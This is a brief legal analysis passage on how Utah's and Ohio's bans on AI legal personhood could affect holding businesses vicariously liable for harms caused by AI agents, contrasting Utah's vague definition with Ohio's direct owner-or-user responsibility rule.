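Some bans on AI personhood could make it harder to hold a business vicariously liable for an AI agent's wrong. Utah defines legal personhood as "legal rights and obligations", so a court there might have to decide whether obligations alone count. Ohio's bill is clearer, because under it an AI system cannot bear liability in its own right. That would make vicarious liability hard to establish, though the bill makes the owner or user directly responsible. Utah's ban has no such rule, so if it does block vicarious liability, the victim of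 an AI agent's mistake would need some other claim against the business that used the agent.
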